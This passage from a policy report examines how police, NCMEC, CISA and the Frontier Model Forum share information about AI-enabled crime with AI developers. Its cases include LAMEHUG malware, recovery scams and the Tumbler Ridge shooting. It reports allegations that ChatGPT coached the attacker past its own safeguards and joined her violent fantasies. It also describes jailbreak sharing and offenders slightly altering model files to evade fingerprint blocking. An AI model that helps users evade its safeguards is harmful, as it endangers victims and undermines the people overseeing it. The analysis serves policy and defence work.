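| A server the offender rents | Probably nobody but the offender | The company renting out the server, if it learns of the misuse |
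| The offender's own computer | Nobody but the offender | Nobody, unless police seize the computer |

Alibaba couldn't close an account at Hugging Face, but it could train its next model to refuse requests like LAMEHUG's. However, those requests were for commands to examine a computer and collect files, and system administrators ask for much the same thing every day. A model that refused them would be less useful, and APT28 could keep using the old one.

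CERT-UA's discovery was therefore much more useful to Hugging Face than to Alibaba. It could have given Hugging Face a list of accounts to investigate immediately, but for Alibaba it was mainly a report of a trend.

A ban by the host has limits too. The attackers could open new accounts, move to another host that offers the same model, or rent a server and run Qwen themselves, though each of these takes some effort. The "32B" in the model's name means that it has about 32 billion parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. That makes it too large to send as an email attachment, so malware that uses it has to contact another computer. A connection to an unknown server is more likely to attract the attention of a network's defenders than a connection to a well-known AI service, which may look innocent.

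Suspending the accounts would disable the copies of LAMEHUG already in circulation, but it wouldn't stop the group that wrote them. If a future model is small enough to be bundled with the malware and good enough to be useful, the malware won't need a hosted model. A CERT's report would then still help the defenders of other networks, but no AI company could cut off the attackers.

### The fake law firms

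People who have lost money to one scam are often targets for another. On August 11, 2023, the FBI warned about companies that falsely claimed they could recover money lost in cryptocurrency investment scams. On June 24, 2024, it updated the warning to cover fake lawyers from nonexistent law firms, who contacted victims through social media and messaging apps. To seem genuine, they claimed to be working on the victim's case with the FBI, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau or another agency.

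In another update, published on August 13, 2025, the FBI advised people to verify that anyone claiming to work for the government really did, to demand notarised proof of identity from supposed lawyers, and to keep records, including recordings of video chats. A recording could help a specialist decide whether a supposed lawyer's face was fake, but it wouldn't show which chatbot, if any, had written his letters.

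In February 2026 OpenAI announced it had banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts behind this kind of scam. NTD's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) covered OpenAI's threat report on February 25, just over six months after the FBI's latest alert.

OpenAI cites the alert, so the FBI's information reached OpenAI before it published the report. But the citation doesn't show whether the alert prompted the investigation or OpenAI found it while investigating.

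The earlier alerts make it even harder to tell whether the August 2025 alert prompted the investigation. OpenAI could have started looking for recovery scams in 2023 or 2024, in which case it would have learned little from the latest alert. It could narrow this down by publishing the date its investigators first examined one of the accounts. If that was before August 13, 2025, the latest alert can't have prompted the investigation.

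A public alert like this one could well be enough to start a search. It describes the trick in detail, names no victim and raises no confidentiality problem. An investigator at OpenAI could look for users who write to scam victims on behalf of a law firm. Real lawyers do this too, so the investigator would need a better sign, such as a user who writes as lawyers from four different firms, or who drafts both the lawyer's letter and the "FBI" letter that vouches for the lawyer.

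The search would be much quicker with the fake firms' names, web domains and phone numbers, which victims send to the FBI's complaint center.

Information could also have gone from OpenAI to the FBI, which could have used OpenAI's customer records to connect complaints from victims who had each dealt with a different "firm". OpenAI's write-up of this scam mentions the ban but doesn't mention sharing anything with the authorities. That may be an omission, because OpenAI did mention sharing in the Poipet case.

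The FBI does record the use of AI when victims can see it. A later FBI alert is about criminals who pose as FBI staff handling online crime complaints, again to defraud people who have already lost money. It describes AI-generated videos that promote the scheme.

### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people at a home and a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT in June 2025 and had not told the police.

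The company explained the ban in a February 26 letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the account and passed it to human reviewers, who banned it for breaking the rules. They did not refer the user to the police because they found no "credible and imminent planning" of violence, which was the test for a referral.

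British Columbia disputes this. On September 21, the province and the local school board sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California. The complaint alleges that reviewers did identify a credible risk and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the company's leaders declined (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). The province asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). No court has tested these claims. When Sharma wrote, OpenAI had not yet answered the substance of any of the 38 Tumbler Ridge lawsuits in the California court, most of them filed by victims' families.

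Unlike LAMEHUG and the fake law firms, this case involved violence by a person who used a chatbot, and the chatbot's part in it is in dispute. In September, Mark Follman of Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had taught the attacker how to get around its own safeguards (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*). In November, he alleged that it had also given her advice about 3D-printed weapon accessories and joined in violent fantasies (Joveski, 2026, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*).

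The shooting fits the definition of AI-enabled crime if the weapons allegations are right, because the attacker would then have used AI for part of the preparation. It doesn't fit if she mostly talked to ChatGPT about violence, although the chats would still have been a warning. Outsiders can't easily check what the chats contain because OpenAI has asked the judge to keep the records sealed. OpenAI also wants the lawsuits dismissed and argues that conversations with AI deserve the same free-speech protection as books and video games, according to McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*.

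### How OpenAI found the second account

The attacker had opened a second ChatGPT account, and OpenAI's system for catching banned users who return missed her. O'Leary writes that OpenAI discovered the account "after the name of the Tumbler Ridge perpetrator was released publicly" and then gave it to the police. AP (2026) adds that the RCMP announced the name.

Information from the police therefore very likely led OpenAI to the account. The letter says "after" rather than "because", but a company would need a name to search its customer records, and nobody has suggested another explanation. OpenAI probably also needed the name to recognise the banned account as hers.

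OpenAI learned the name from the RCMP's public announcement, though, and not from a tip sent to the company. This works for a mass shooting, where police name the attacker within days and the case gets national attention. It wouldn't work for a fraud in which the suspect's name never becomes public, or for a common name that matches 5,000 customers.

OpenAI made the first direct contact on record. The British Columbia premier's office said in a statement that a provincial representative met OpenAI employees on February 11, the day after the shooting, about the company's interest in opening an office in Canada. The statement is quoted by The Post Millennial, a partisan news site relaying the Globe and Mail's reporting. On February 12 OpenAI asked for a contact at the RCMP, and the province's director of policing connected them. The premier's office says OpenAI didn't tell anyone in the government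 that it might hold evidence about the shootings.

In *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026), a police spokesman likewise confirms that OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. He also says investigators were reviewing the attacker's devices and online activity, so they might have found the accounts anyway. OpenAI, which has hundreds of millions of users, evidently had no ready contact at Canada's national police force and had to ask a provincial government for an introduction.

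### What OpenAI promised and what it has done

O'Leary's letter came two days after a meeting with Canadian ministers. In it, OpenAI promised to keep improving its rules for referring users to the police, set up direct points of contact with Canadian police, point distressed users to local help, and get better at detecting banned users who return. It also promised to periodically review the thresholds that its automated systems use to flag possible violence.

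The letter says that OpenAI began revising its criteria for referrals with outside experts several months before the shooting. Under the revised criteria, a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company would call the police. O'Leary writes that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under these rules if it discovered it today. AP reported that police would have heard about the account if the steps in the letter had been in place at the time.

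If the new rules were in force before February 10, they came too late for this account, because OpenAI had already finished reviewing it. A looser rule catches old cases only if someone reviews them again. Solomon seems to have noticed this, because he asked Altman in early March to have OpenAI recheck every message it had flagged in the past year, according to Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. Altman agreed to review past cases, report any that met the new standard to the RCMP, and set up the direct contact, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. CKOM reported the same commitments. Both accounts rely on the minister's description of the meeting.

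Altman later apologised to the community in a written statement quoted by DW: "I am deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement."

The clearest sign of progress is the referral policy. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published on April 28, sets out a process that works roughly like this:

1. Automated systems flag a conversation or account.
2. Trained reviewers read it in context, including the user's behaviour over time, and can ban the user.
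3. Signs of serious harm in the real world trigger a deeper investigation, in which staff assess the risk against structured criteria.
4. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

The policy repeats the looser rule about target, means and timing. It also says OpenAI may ban a user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones, and ChatGPT points people to local crisis services. It gives no figures for how often these measures work.

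On October 30, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter. Rijo points out that the company didn't say which countries received them, how many led to arrests or how the total compared with earlier quarters. So readers can't tell whether the new criteria increased referrals or whether any went to the RCMP. OpenAI promised a safety report every six months, with the first due in early 2027.

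The company announced new safeguards on the same day. ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks and less practical information about weapons to users the company believes are under 18. It would also be able to end chats with people who seem fixated on violence, and OpenAI might temporarily pause an account after several such chats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). The timing suggests that Tumbler Ridge contributed to these changes, but the police investigation may not have, since lawsuits, ministers and reporters had been pressing the company for months. In July, the RCMP described the investigation as still "active and ongoing" (Hitchins, 2026, *Tumbler Ridge RCMP detachment updates on shooting investigation*), which gives officers a good reason not to share their findings.

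It is unclear whether the direct contact with the RCMP is now working, or what the review of past cases found. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that British Columbia alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI never delivered the safety reforms it had promised, though at least the referral policy did appear.

### A contact in one direction

OpenAI designed the contact for sending information to the police. O'Leary wrote that its purpose is to "provide information expeditiously to Canadian authorities" when OpenAI makes a referral. Shankar (2026), in *OpenAI pledges to improve safety measures following B.C. shooting*, describes it as a way to "exchange" information, which goes further than the letter. An RCMP officer who has a name and a phone number at OpenAI could use them, but OpenAI hasn't promised that anyone will act on what the officer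 says.

The April policy doesn't mention a way for police to send in tips either. It says that law enforcement experts advise OpenAI, so some general police knowledge reaches the people who write the rules. The RCMP could offer more specific information, such as a suspect's name on the night of an attack, before it is public. OpenAI could then immediately search for that person's accounts and preserve the chats. Some people would object on privacy grounds to police giving a suspect's name to a private company.

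Police could also tell OpenAI how its referrals turned out, which the company needs to know to judge where to set its threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers see 10,000 worrying accounts in three months and that 20 of these users are about to attack someone. Under a strict rule, OpenAI refers 60 people and catches 8 of the 20. Under a looser rule, it refers 200 and catches 14. OpenAI catches six more attackers under the looser rule, but the number of harmless people who may get a police visit rises from 52 to 186. Reasonable people could disagree about which rule is better, but OpenAI can't make this comparison without learning which of its referrals were right.

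OpenAI says its referrals "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo notes that it supports this claim with links to two news stories. One is about a farmer in Brazil accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released in August with an electronic bracelet. He denies guilt through his lawyer, who complains that investigators received only what the man typed and not ChatGPT's replies.

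Outcomes reported in the news may be the only ones that OpenAI can discuss in public. If it relies on news stories to learn what happened, it will hear about arrests and trials but rarely about false alarms, such as an officer visiting a user and finding a teenager writing a horror story. It would need to know about those false alarms to make the rule more precise. In the Brazilian case, an answer from the local police would have to pass through a ministry and the FBI before it reached the company.

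### What ordinary cases may look like

These three cases have a public record because they were unusual. LAMEHUG was the first known malware of its kind and targeted a government at war. The FBI had issued several alerts about the fake law firms. After Tumbler Ridge, ministers summoned OpenAI to explain itself. A retired teacher who loses $9,000 to a chatbot-written romance scam gets no such attention, so her case could easily stop at an earlier step than any of these three.

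Attention can also make a company respond when it otherwise wouldn't. OpenAI searched for the attacker's accounts after a massacre, and it wrote to a minister who had just questioned it in person. The shooting is therefore poor evidence of how OpenAI would respond to a small-town constable who emailed about a local stalker. The constable might wait weeks for a reply, or might get one in an hour from a competent team that has never appeared in the news.

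Reporting might even work better in ordinary cases in some respects, because a company may find it easier to act on a routine report of a scammer's email address than on a disputed judgment about whether a teenager is dangerous. Fraud teams and AI companies could be exchanging such details every week without much reason to announce it. A police announcement probably led OpenAI to the second account, but the public knows this only because a minister asked the company to explain itself in writing, which a minister would not do after a burglary.

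## Child sexual abuse material and its mandatory reporting system

When a US company such as OpenAI becomes aware of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service, federal law requires it to report the material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit organisation that passes the report to police. By contrast, OpenAI could decide for itself whether to tell the police about the Tumbler Ridge attacker's first account.

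Most information in this system goes from companies to police. Much less comes back, but it includes some things that police and banks don't seem to send AI companies about fraud.

### How a report reaches the police

NCMEC has run its CyberTipline since 1998. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, it works roughly like this:

1. A company becomes aware of apparent abuse material, or of someone enticing or trafficking a child online.
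2. The company sends NCMEC a report. A good one includes the file, the user's details and a clue to where the user or the child is.
3. NCMEC's software recognises files that its analysts have already labelled. The analysts label new ones and look for children in immediate danger. NCMEC escalated more than 53,000 urgent reports in 2025.
4. NCMEC works out where the offence happened and refers the report to police there, which in 77% of cases means outside the US.

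The law requires companies to report the abuse material they find, but not to search for it. The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, and companies sent all but about 170,000 of them. More than 2,000 companies have registered to send reports, but only about 300 sent any that year, and five of them sent over three-quarters of the total.

A moderator who finds an abuse image knows where to send it because there is only one recipient, whereas the bank analyst in the hypothetical voice-cloning case had to work out which company to contact.

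A report that reaches the right place can still contain too little information to be useful. In 2025, more than 10% of companies' reports didn't have enough information for NCMEC to tell where the offence took place. Federal agencies can see those reports, but NCMEC can't choose a local force to investigate them. In 2024, Stanford researchers who studied the CyberTipline had already found that police struggled to tell which reports were urgent, partly because companies left out important details.

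### What comes back to the companies

NCMEC mainly sends companies a list of digital fingerprints, or hashes, of known abuse images and videos. Analysts review each image or video at least three times before adding its fingerprint to the list. By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million fingerprints with 78 companies. An AI developer can check the pictures its users upload and its training data against the list.

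Using the list is voluntary in the US, and only 78 of the 2,000 registered companies do. The biggest platforms may well be among them, in which case the list covers much more of the traffic than that fraction suggests. The UK is moving towards compulsory checks. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British counterpart of NCMEC's tipline, reports in *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery* that Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, has extended fingerprint matching to more sites, including pornography services. Martin (2026) explains in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* that large platforms will also have to look for abuse material that nobody has fingerprinted, but only in what users share publicly. Those rules start in February 2027 if Parliament approves them.

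A fingerprint is less useful against AI-generated images than against old photographs. It can stop an offender from uploading a known photograph to an image editor and can keep such photographs out of training data, but it can't catch a new image that a model has created from a written prompt. A developer also can't learn from a fingerprint how an offender got past its safeguards.

NCMEC also tells companies when it learns that explicit images of a child are on their services. It sent more than 172,000 of these notices in 2025, and the images came down after an average of 2.6 days. Staff track each case and keep sending notices until the company deals with it. FinCEN and IC3 don't appear to do anything like this for fraud. However, the notices go to the company whose service displays the image, which often won't be the company whose model made it.

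As a third kind of feedback, NCMEC notifies companies whose reports consistently lack substance and publishes the names of the worst. Its list for 2025 has 12 companies, each of which sent at least 100 reports, more than half without enough information to locate the offence. Four are AI businesses: Amazon AI Services, Character Technologies, Invoke AI and X.AI. NCMEC says reports from Amazon AI Services, X.AI and the dating app Grindr improved significantly in the first months of 2026.

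This is the best public evidence that an organisation between AI companies and the police can get those companies to change something. The companies changed their reports, but may not have changed their models. Journalists had also been asking Amazon about its reports in January, so the pressure didn't come only from NCMEC.

Companies don't seem to hear back about the outcome of their reports. NCMEC describes its services to companies in some detail but doesn't mention telling them whether police found the offender or the child. It does publish a collection of news stories about successful cases, where a company may learn what happened to its report. Police can also contact a company directly. If a detective follows up a report with a warrant for the user's chats, the company at least learns that somebody read the report.

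An AI developer could learn a lot from the outcome of a police investigation into a user it reported. Suppose an image-editing company reports a man, and police arrest him and find that he altered photographs from a school's website and used some of them for blackmail. The company knew that he had uploaded pictures of children, but not where he got them, whether he knew the children, or which of his 300 edits he used for blackmail. It could use that information to decide which editing functions to restrict.

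### Why OpenAI's reports increased so much

OpenAI sent NCMEC 947 reports in the first half of 2024. It counted 75,027 in the first half of 2025 and 126,597 in the first half of 2026, so the number grew 79-fold in the first year and by 69% in the second.

Offending on OpenAI's services is very unlikely to have grown 79-fold in a year. The number of users grew, which would produce more reports even if the proportion of offenders stayed the same. Each new way to upload or edit pictures also creates a new source of reports, because a text-only chatbot can't receive an illegal photograph. OpenAI may have become better at detection too. If a company starts checking every upload against NCMEC's fingerprints, its reports will jump even if its users don't change their behavior.

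The REPORT Act of 2024 extended the reporting duty to online enticement and child sex trafficking. Across all companies, reports of enticement rose by 158% in 2025 and reports of trafficking by 323%. NCMEC attributes part of both increases to the new law.

OpenAI's figures also don't show how many offenders there were. The company may send several reports about one user or one file, and it counts later additions to a report separately. In the first half of 2025, OpenAI reported 74,559 pieces of content, about one per report, so a user with 40 illegal files might account for dozens of reports. OpenAI could make the figures much more informative by also publishing how many different users it reported.

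### The million reports from Amazon

NCMEC's totals for AI-related reports rose even faster than OpenAI's. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives 4,700 for 2023, 67,000 for 2024 and 1.5 million for 2025. Most of the 2025 reports had nothing to do with users of AI:

| Subject of the AI-related report | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's screening of training data | More than 1.1 million |
| Other abuse material that companies found in training data | More than 12,000 |
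| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | More than 7,000 |
| Users uploading a file and typing a prompt to try to generate such material | More than 30,000 |
| Users putting an abuse file into an AI tool or altering it, with no prompt in the report | More than 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as sexual exploitation through chat | More than 3,000 |
| AI involved, but the report doesn't show how | More than 133,000 |

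Amazon compared its training data with fingerprints of known abuse images and reported every match. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) says that Fallon McNulty, the head of the CyberTipline, told reporters in January 2026 that these reports contained "very little to almost no information". NCMEC has since confirmed that none of the 1.1 million reports identified an offender or a victim in a way police could act on.

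The reporting form had a single checkbox for "Generative AI", which led many people to believe that reports with the box ticked were about AI-generated images. Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that companies ticked it for very different things, including an AI-made image, a written request for one, and an old photograph in training data. In the first half of 2025, NCMEC received 485,000 reports with the box ticked, and the New York Times wrote of a flood of AI-generated images. But 380,000 of the reports came from Amazon, which later said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material.

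Many of Amazon's reports may not have concerned abuse material. The company had set its scanner to flag doubtful matches, and it acknowledged that a high percentage were false. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it had learned this only in January 2026. NCMEC couldn't have discovered the errors by itself, because Amazon's reports included neither the file nor its fingerprint.

In Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon defends itself by saying it can't provide as much detail about training data as about a consumer product. This is partly fair, since a picture collected from the public web has no customer account attached to it. But it does have a web address, which NCMEC could use to ask the site to remove the picture. The improvement in early 2026 suggests that Amazon could have sent more useful reports earlier.

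Amazon has a seat on NCMEC's board, and in 2025 it helped pay for improvements to the system that processes CyberTipline reports. Yet when Amazon AI Services' reports rose from about 84 a day in 2024 to more than 2,000 a day, the public explanation came from journalists. It is unclear whether NCMEC asked Amazon about the increase and got no answer, or didn't ask.

The misunderstanding has persisted. In July 2026, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the child-safety organisation Thorn presented *Position*, a paper on AI-generated abuse material that still describes more than 440,000 reports from early 2025 as reports of AI-generated material. A developer or minister who relied on that number would badly misjudge where the problem was.

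A better reporting form would help. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it had begun a multi-year modernisation that should allow more detailed reports, but that companies would still decide what to put in them. Companies have made little use of the existing option to mark a file as AI-generated. From 2023 to 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 AI-generated images and videos in the reports, while companies had marked about 11,000.

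### Why developers can't test their own models

A company that wants to know whether its chatbot will write a scam letter can ask it for one. That was how the AI Security Institute tested 14 models for fraud. With abuse images, the tester would commit a crime if the test succeeded. *Position* sets out who may do what under US law:

| | AI developers | Hotlines such as NCMEC | Police |
|---|---|---|---|
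| Use fingerprints of abuse material | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hold the material | No, with narrow exceptions | Yes | Yes |
| Train software on it | No, with narrow exceptions | Yes | Yes |
| Generate it to test a model | No | No | Yes |

Only police are allowed to test a model by prompting it to produce child sexual abuse material, and they may lack the money or technical skill to do so. NCMEC's analysts know this material extremely well but can't run the test. The developer knows the model but can't run the test or study the material.

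Developers therefore either skip the test or try a harmless substitute. *Position* describes one such substitute, in which researchers trained image generators on pictures of blonde people and, separately, pictures of people wearing glasses. The models could then generate pictures of blonde people wearing glasses, although the training data contained none. By the same logic, a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and legal adult pornography might be able to combine them, even if its developer removed every abuse image from the training data. The experiment makes this risk plausible, but it can't show whether a particular developer's model will combine them.

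*Position* also warns that testers' prompts may not resemble what offenders type. Police find prompts on suspects' computers, and could give developers a list of the wording and tricks offenders use without sending any images. Developers could use the list to improve the classifiers that screen requests. Lawyers would have to check the list first, since some written material about child abuse is illegal in the UK.

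This would do little about most AI-generated abuse material, which comes from open-weight models, often ones that offenders have trained further on abuse images at home. Companies that host models can use fingerprints of known abusive models to block uploads. But the usual fingerprint recognises only an exact copy of the file, so an offender can change the file slightly and upload it again.

### The UK's testing defence

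In its November 2025 *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, the British government acknowledged that companies were "legally blocked" from testing a model's ability to produce abuse material, or faced "significant legal risk" if they did, and so couldn't find out when their safeguards failed.

The Crime and Policing Bill already let ministers authorise tests for child abuse images. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) explains that the government widened this to cover advice on grooming, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Under section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a secretary of state can now make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to the relevant offences. The testers may check whether someone built a tool to make illegal material, or whether an ordinary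 model can be used to make it.

This power came into force on June 29, 2026, two months after the act passed. Before anyone can be authorised under it, ministers have to write regulations and both Houses of Parliament have to approve them. A minister then has to authorise each tester. The regulations can set conditions, make it an offence to break them, and impose fees. It is unclear whether ministers have made any regulations yet. Until they do, a British developer that runs the test takes the same legal risk as before.

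The act also creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to produce child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence had not come into force by August 2026. A UK government factsheet on the act (2026) says the offence is aimed at people who adapt models for this purpose and won't criminalise developers whose models they misuse.

Once testing begins, developers could use what police know to improve their safeguards more directly. For example, an authorised tester could try prompts that police had found on offenders' computers on a new model and tell the developer that 3 of 200 worked. The developer could fix the weakness before release without seeing an illegal image. This would be much quicker than waiting for NCMEC to receive reports about the finished product. American developers would still need a British tester or a change in US law,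 because the UK defence doesn't protect anyone from prosecution in the US.

### What fraud and hacking teams could copy

A single recipient for reports would be the easiest feature of this system to copy, and it doesn't depend on the material being illegal. IC3 already collects fraud complaints from the public, and FinCEN collects reports from banks. Both could adopt NCMEC's practice of contacting companies and following up.

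NCMEC's notices are a good model for reporting AI-enabled crime to developers because they also cover content that may be legal, such as non-explicit pictures of a known victim or comments that reveal personal information. The company that receives a notice decides under its own terms of service whether to remove the content or block the user. A fraud center could similarly send OpenAI a scammer's email address, ask what the company had done about it, and ask again a week later. It could then publish how often each company acted.

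A duty to report would be harder to copy for other crimes. A moderator can usually recognise an abuse image, and the image is illegal whatever the user meant to do with it. A love letter or a program that scans a network is illegal only in some circumstances, which the developer often can't see. A developer with a legal duty to report apparent fraud would probably report every doubtful case to protect itself. Amazon did this even with fingerprint matches, which are much clearer evidence than a suspicious love letter.

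Copying this duty would also put it on the wrong parties, because it makes companies report what they have seen to the police. It would produce more reports like OpenAI's referrals. To inform developers, lawmakers would have to put a duty on police, banks or CERTs instead, and these have confidentiality rules that technology companies don't.

Shared fingerprints work well for abuse images because offenders exchange the same pictures for years. Images of one child have appeared more than 1.4 million times in reports to NCMEC over two decades. Scammers have less reason to repeat themselves, especially now that AI can word each message differently. But they still reuse some files, such as the stolen photographs in a fake dating profile, the template for a forged police letter, or a piece of malware. A shared list of these files' fingerprints would be useful, though many entries would be out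 of date within weeks.

Fraud teams also have an advantage over NCMEC because their evidence is legal to hold. A bank can show a voice company what happened by sending the whole voicemail, subject to privacy rules. The company can listen to it, search its logs for it and use it to train a classifier. *Position* points out that AI labs already do this with malware, building their own examples and training on them.

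Someone would have to check the evidence before it went to a developer. NCMEC's analysts labelled more than 14.6 million files in 2025, and the US Department of Justice helps fund the CyberTipline. A fraud center without enough staff would have to forward victims' complaints unread, and a developer that received a million of them would find them no more useful than NCMEC found Amazon's reports.

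## What the information-sharing bodies carry

A US company that finds child abuse material reports it to NCMEC, but a bank or hospital that finds a criminal using AI has no equally obvious place to report it. Several bodies do pass information about fraud and cyberattacks between companies and governments, and AI developers take part in some of them.

These bodies deal with different kinds of "AI threat". Suppose a criminal gets a chatbot to find a weakness in a clinic's booking software and uses it to steal patient records. The software's maker needs to know about the weakness to fix it. Other AI developers would like to know what the criminal typed, in case the same prompts work on their models. The chatbot's developer needs something that identifies the criminal's account. There is a well-organised channel for reporting the weakness and a private one for sharing the prompts, but hardly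 any channel for passing on information that identifies the account.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body for companies that build the most capable AI models. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information in three categories, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes roughly like this:

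- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws in a model or its safeguards. They include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share technical indicators and information about who may be responsible.
- **Capabilities of concern** are things a model can do that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon or attack computer networks.

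The stated purpose is to manage risks to national security and public safety. The announcement doesn't mention fraud, so whether a fraud case qualifies depends on how the offender used the model. Judging by the forum's descriptions, the categories would probably apply to some real and invented cases as follows:

| Case | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The Poipet scammers use ChatGPT to write and translate messages | Probably not | Translating a love letter requires no trick and no unauthorised access |
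| ShinyHunters affiliates use a stolen API key | Yes | The access is unauthorised |
| Attackers break into networks with Artex | Probably | Offensive hacking is a listed capability of concern |
| A scammer finds a prompt that makes a model produce fake passports (invented) | Partly | The prompt is a jailbreak, but details of the victims and payments don't fit |
| A fraudster clones a company owner's voice (invented) | Probably not | The fraudster may be using the tool in the ordinary way |

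The agreement therefore suits hacking much better than fraud, although fraud accounts for most of the AI-related losses that victims report to the FBI. The company whose AI voice tool a fraudster used may also not be in the forum. ElevenLabs, for example, isn't a member.

The Frontier Model Forum chose this narrow scope on purpose. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, its issue brief from May 2026, argues that a vague mandate burdens participants with low-value information, and that useful information can fail to reach the people who need it if nobody is responsible for receiving it. Amazon's million nearly empty reports to NCMEC are an example of the first problem. Still, the members could add fraud without sharing every scam letter, for example by limiting a fourth category to scam networks that probably use several companies' models.

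The agreement also restricts how members can use the information they receive. The brief lists nine permitted uses, including detecting threats, testing models, improving safeguards and creating artificial training examples to fix a known safety gap. For example, if Anthropic sent the other members a jailbreak, OpenAI could try it on its own models, train them on similar prompts and adjust its monitoring, but couldn't use it for an unrelated commercial purpose.

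Police can't join, and the agreement applies only to member companies. But a detective who found a jailbreak on a suspect's laptop could tell one member, which could pass it to the other five if the police agreed. One report could then allow all six developers to fix the same weakness.

The Frontier Model Forum may eventually share information more widely. In its February 2026 progress report, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, it planned to try sharing with companies outside the forum, starting with other frontier AI developers, and aimed to build more channels with governments and others "as needed". In May it was still exploring what it could appropriately share with governments. Its slides for a workshop that month, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), also state that the forum plays no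 part in mandatory incident reporting.

Some evidence suggests that the agreement works for its intended purpose. The progress report says members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that these supported their efforts to make their models safer. The May brief goes slightly further, crediting the sharing with "concrete safety and security improvements". But neither document says how many items members shared or describes a safeguard that any member changed. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) called the details of the agreement's use unclear. The list of permitted uses has since clarified some of those details.

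Some information about fraud may have passed through the forum informally. By the time it announced the agreement, the forum had tried briefings on members' publications, including OpenAI's threat reports, and had helped notify researchers at other companies. OpenAI's reports describe scams as well as hacking, but the forum doesn't say which parts its briefings covered.

Members can also contact each other directly. OpenAI and WhatsApp's owner, Meta, both belong to the forum, but OpenAI credits the lead in the Poipet case to its "peers at WhatsApp" and doesn't mention the forum. A message between two investigators who know each other may well be a better way to share a list of scammers' phone numbers.

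### The US government's playbook

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), through which companies, US agencies and foreign partners share information about cyberattacks. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) explains how to share information about AI. Participation is voluntary, and organisations outside the JCDC can send information by email.

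CISA's playbook includes a checklist with entries for the model's name, version and developer, the attacker's prompt and the model's response. Other entries cover IP addresses, domains, file fingerprints, the time of the activity and the harm to victims. An incident responder who completed most of the checklist would give the AI developer a good chance of finding the attacker's account.

But CISA designed the checklist mainly for attacks on AI systems. The model's details go under "Affected AI artifact(s) and systems", which suggests something like a company's own chatbot that an intruder has manipulated. Someone using Artex could break into a hospital that has no AI of its own. The hospital's responders could name the attacker's model under a separate entry, "Adversary tooling used", but they would have to realise that CISA wanted this.

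Ordinary fraud seems to fall outside the playbook. CISA excludes what it calls AI safety topics, including risks to human life, health and property, and tells organisations to handle those through their own procedures. The invented bookkeeper lost her firm's money without anyone breaking into a computer. Her bank could email CISA about the loss, but the playbook isn't designed for such cases.

CISA checks and anonymises each report, combines it with other information and decides what to do. It may warn other organisations, notify victims or help disrupt the attacker's infrastructure. CISA doesn't specifically promise to tell the developer whose model the attacker used. It can share information with industry, though, and asking a host to close a malicious account would be a sensible way to disrupt an attack.

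CISA prepared for such incidents with two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an invented emergency. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, industry, federal and international participants discussed how they would respond to an AI security incident and what information they could share with one another. CISA used the second exercise to test a draft of the playbook with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators adopting AI.

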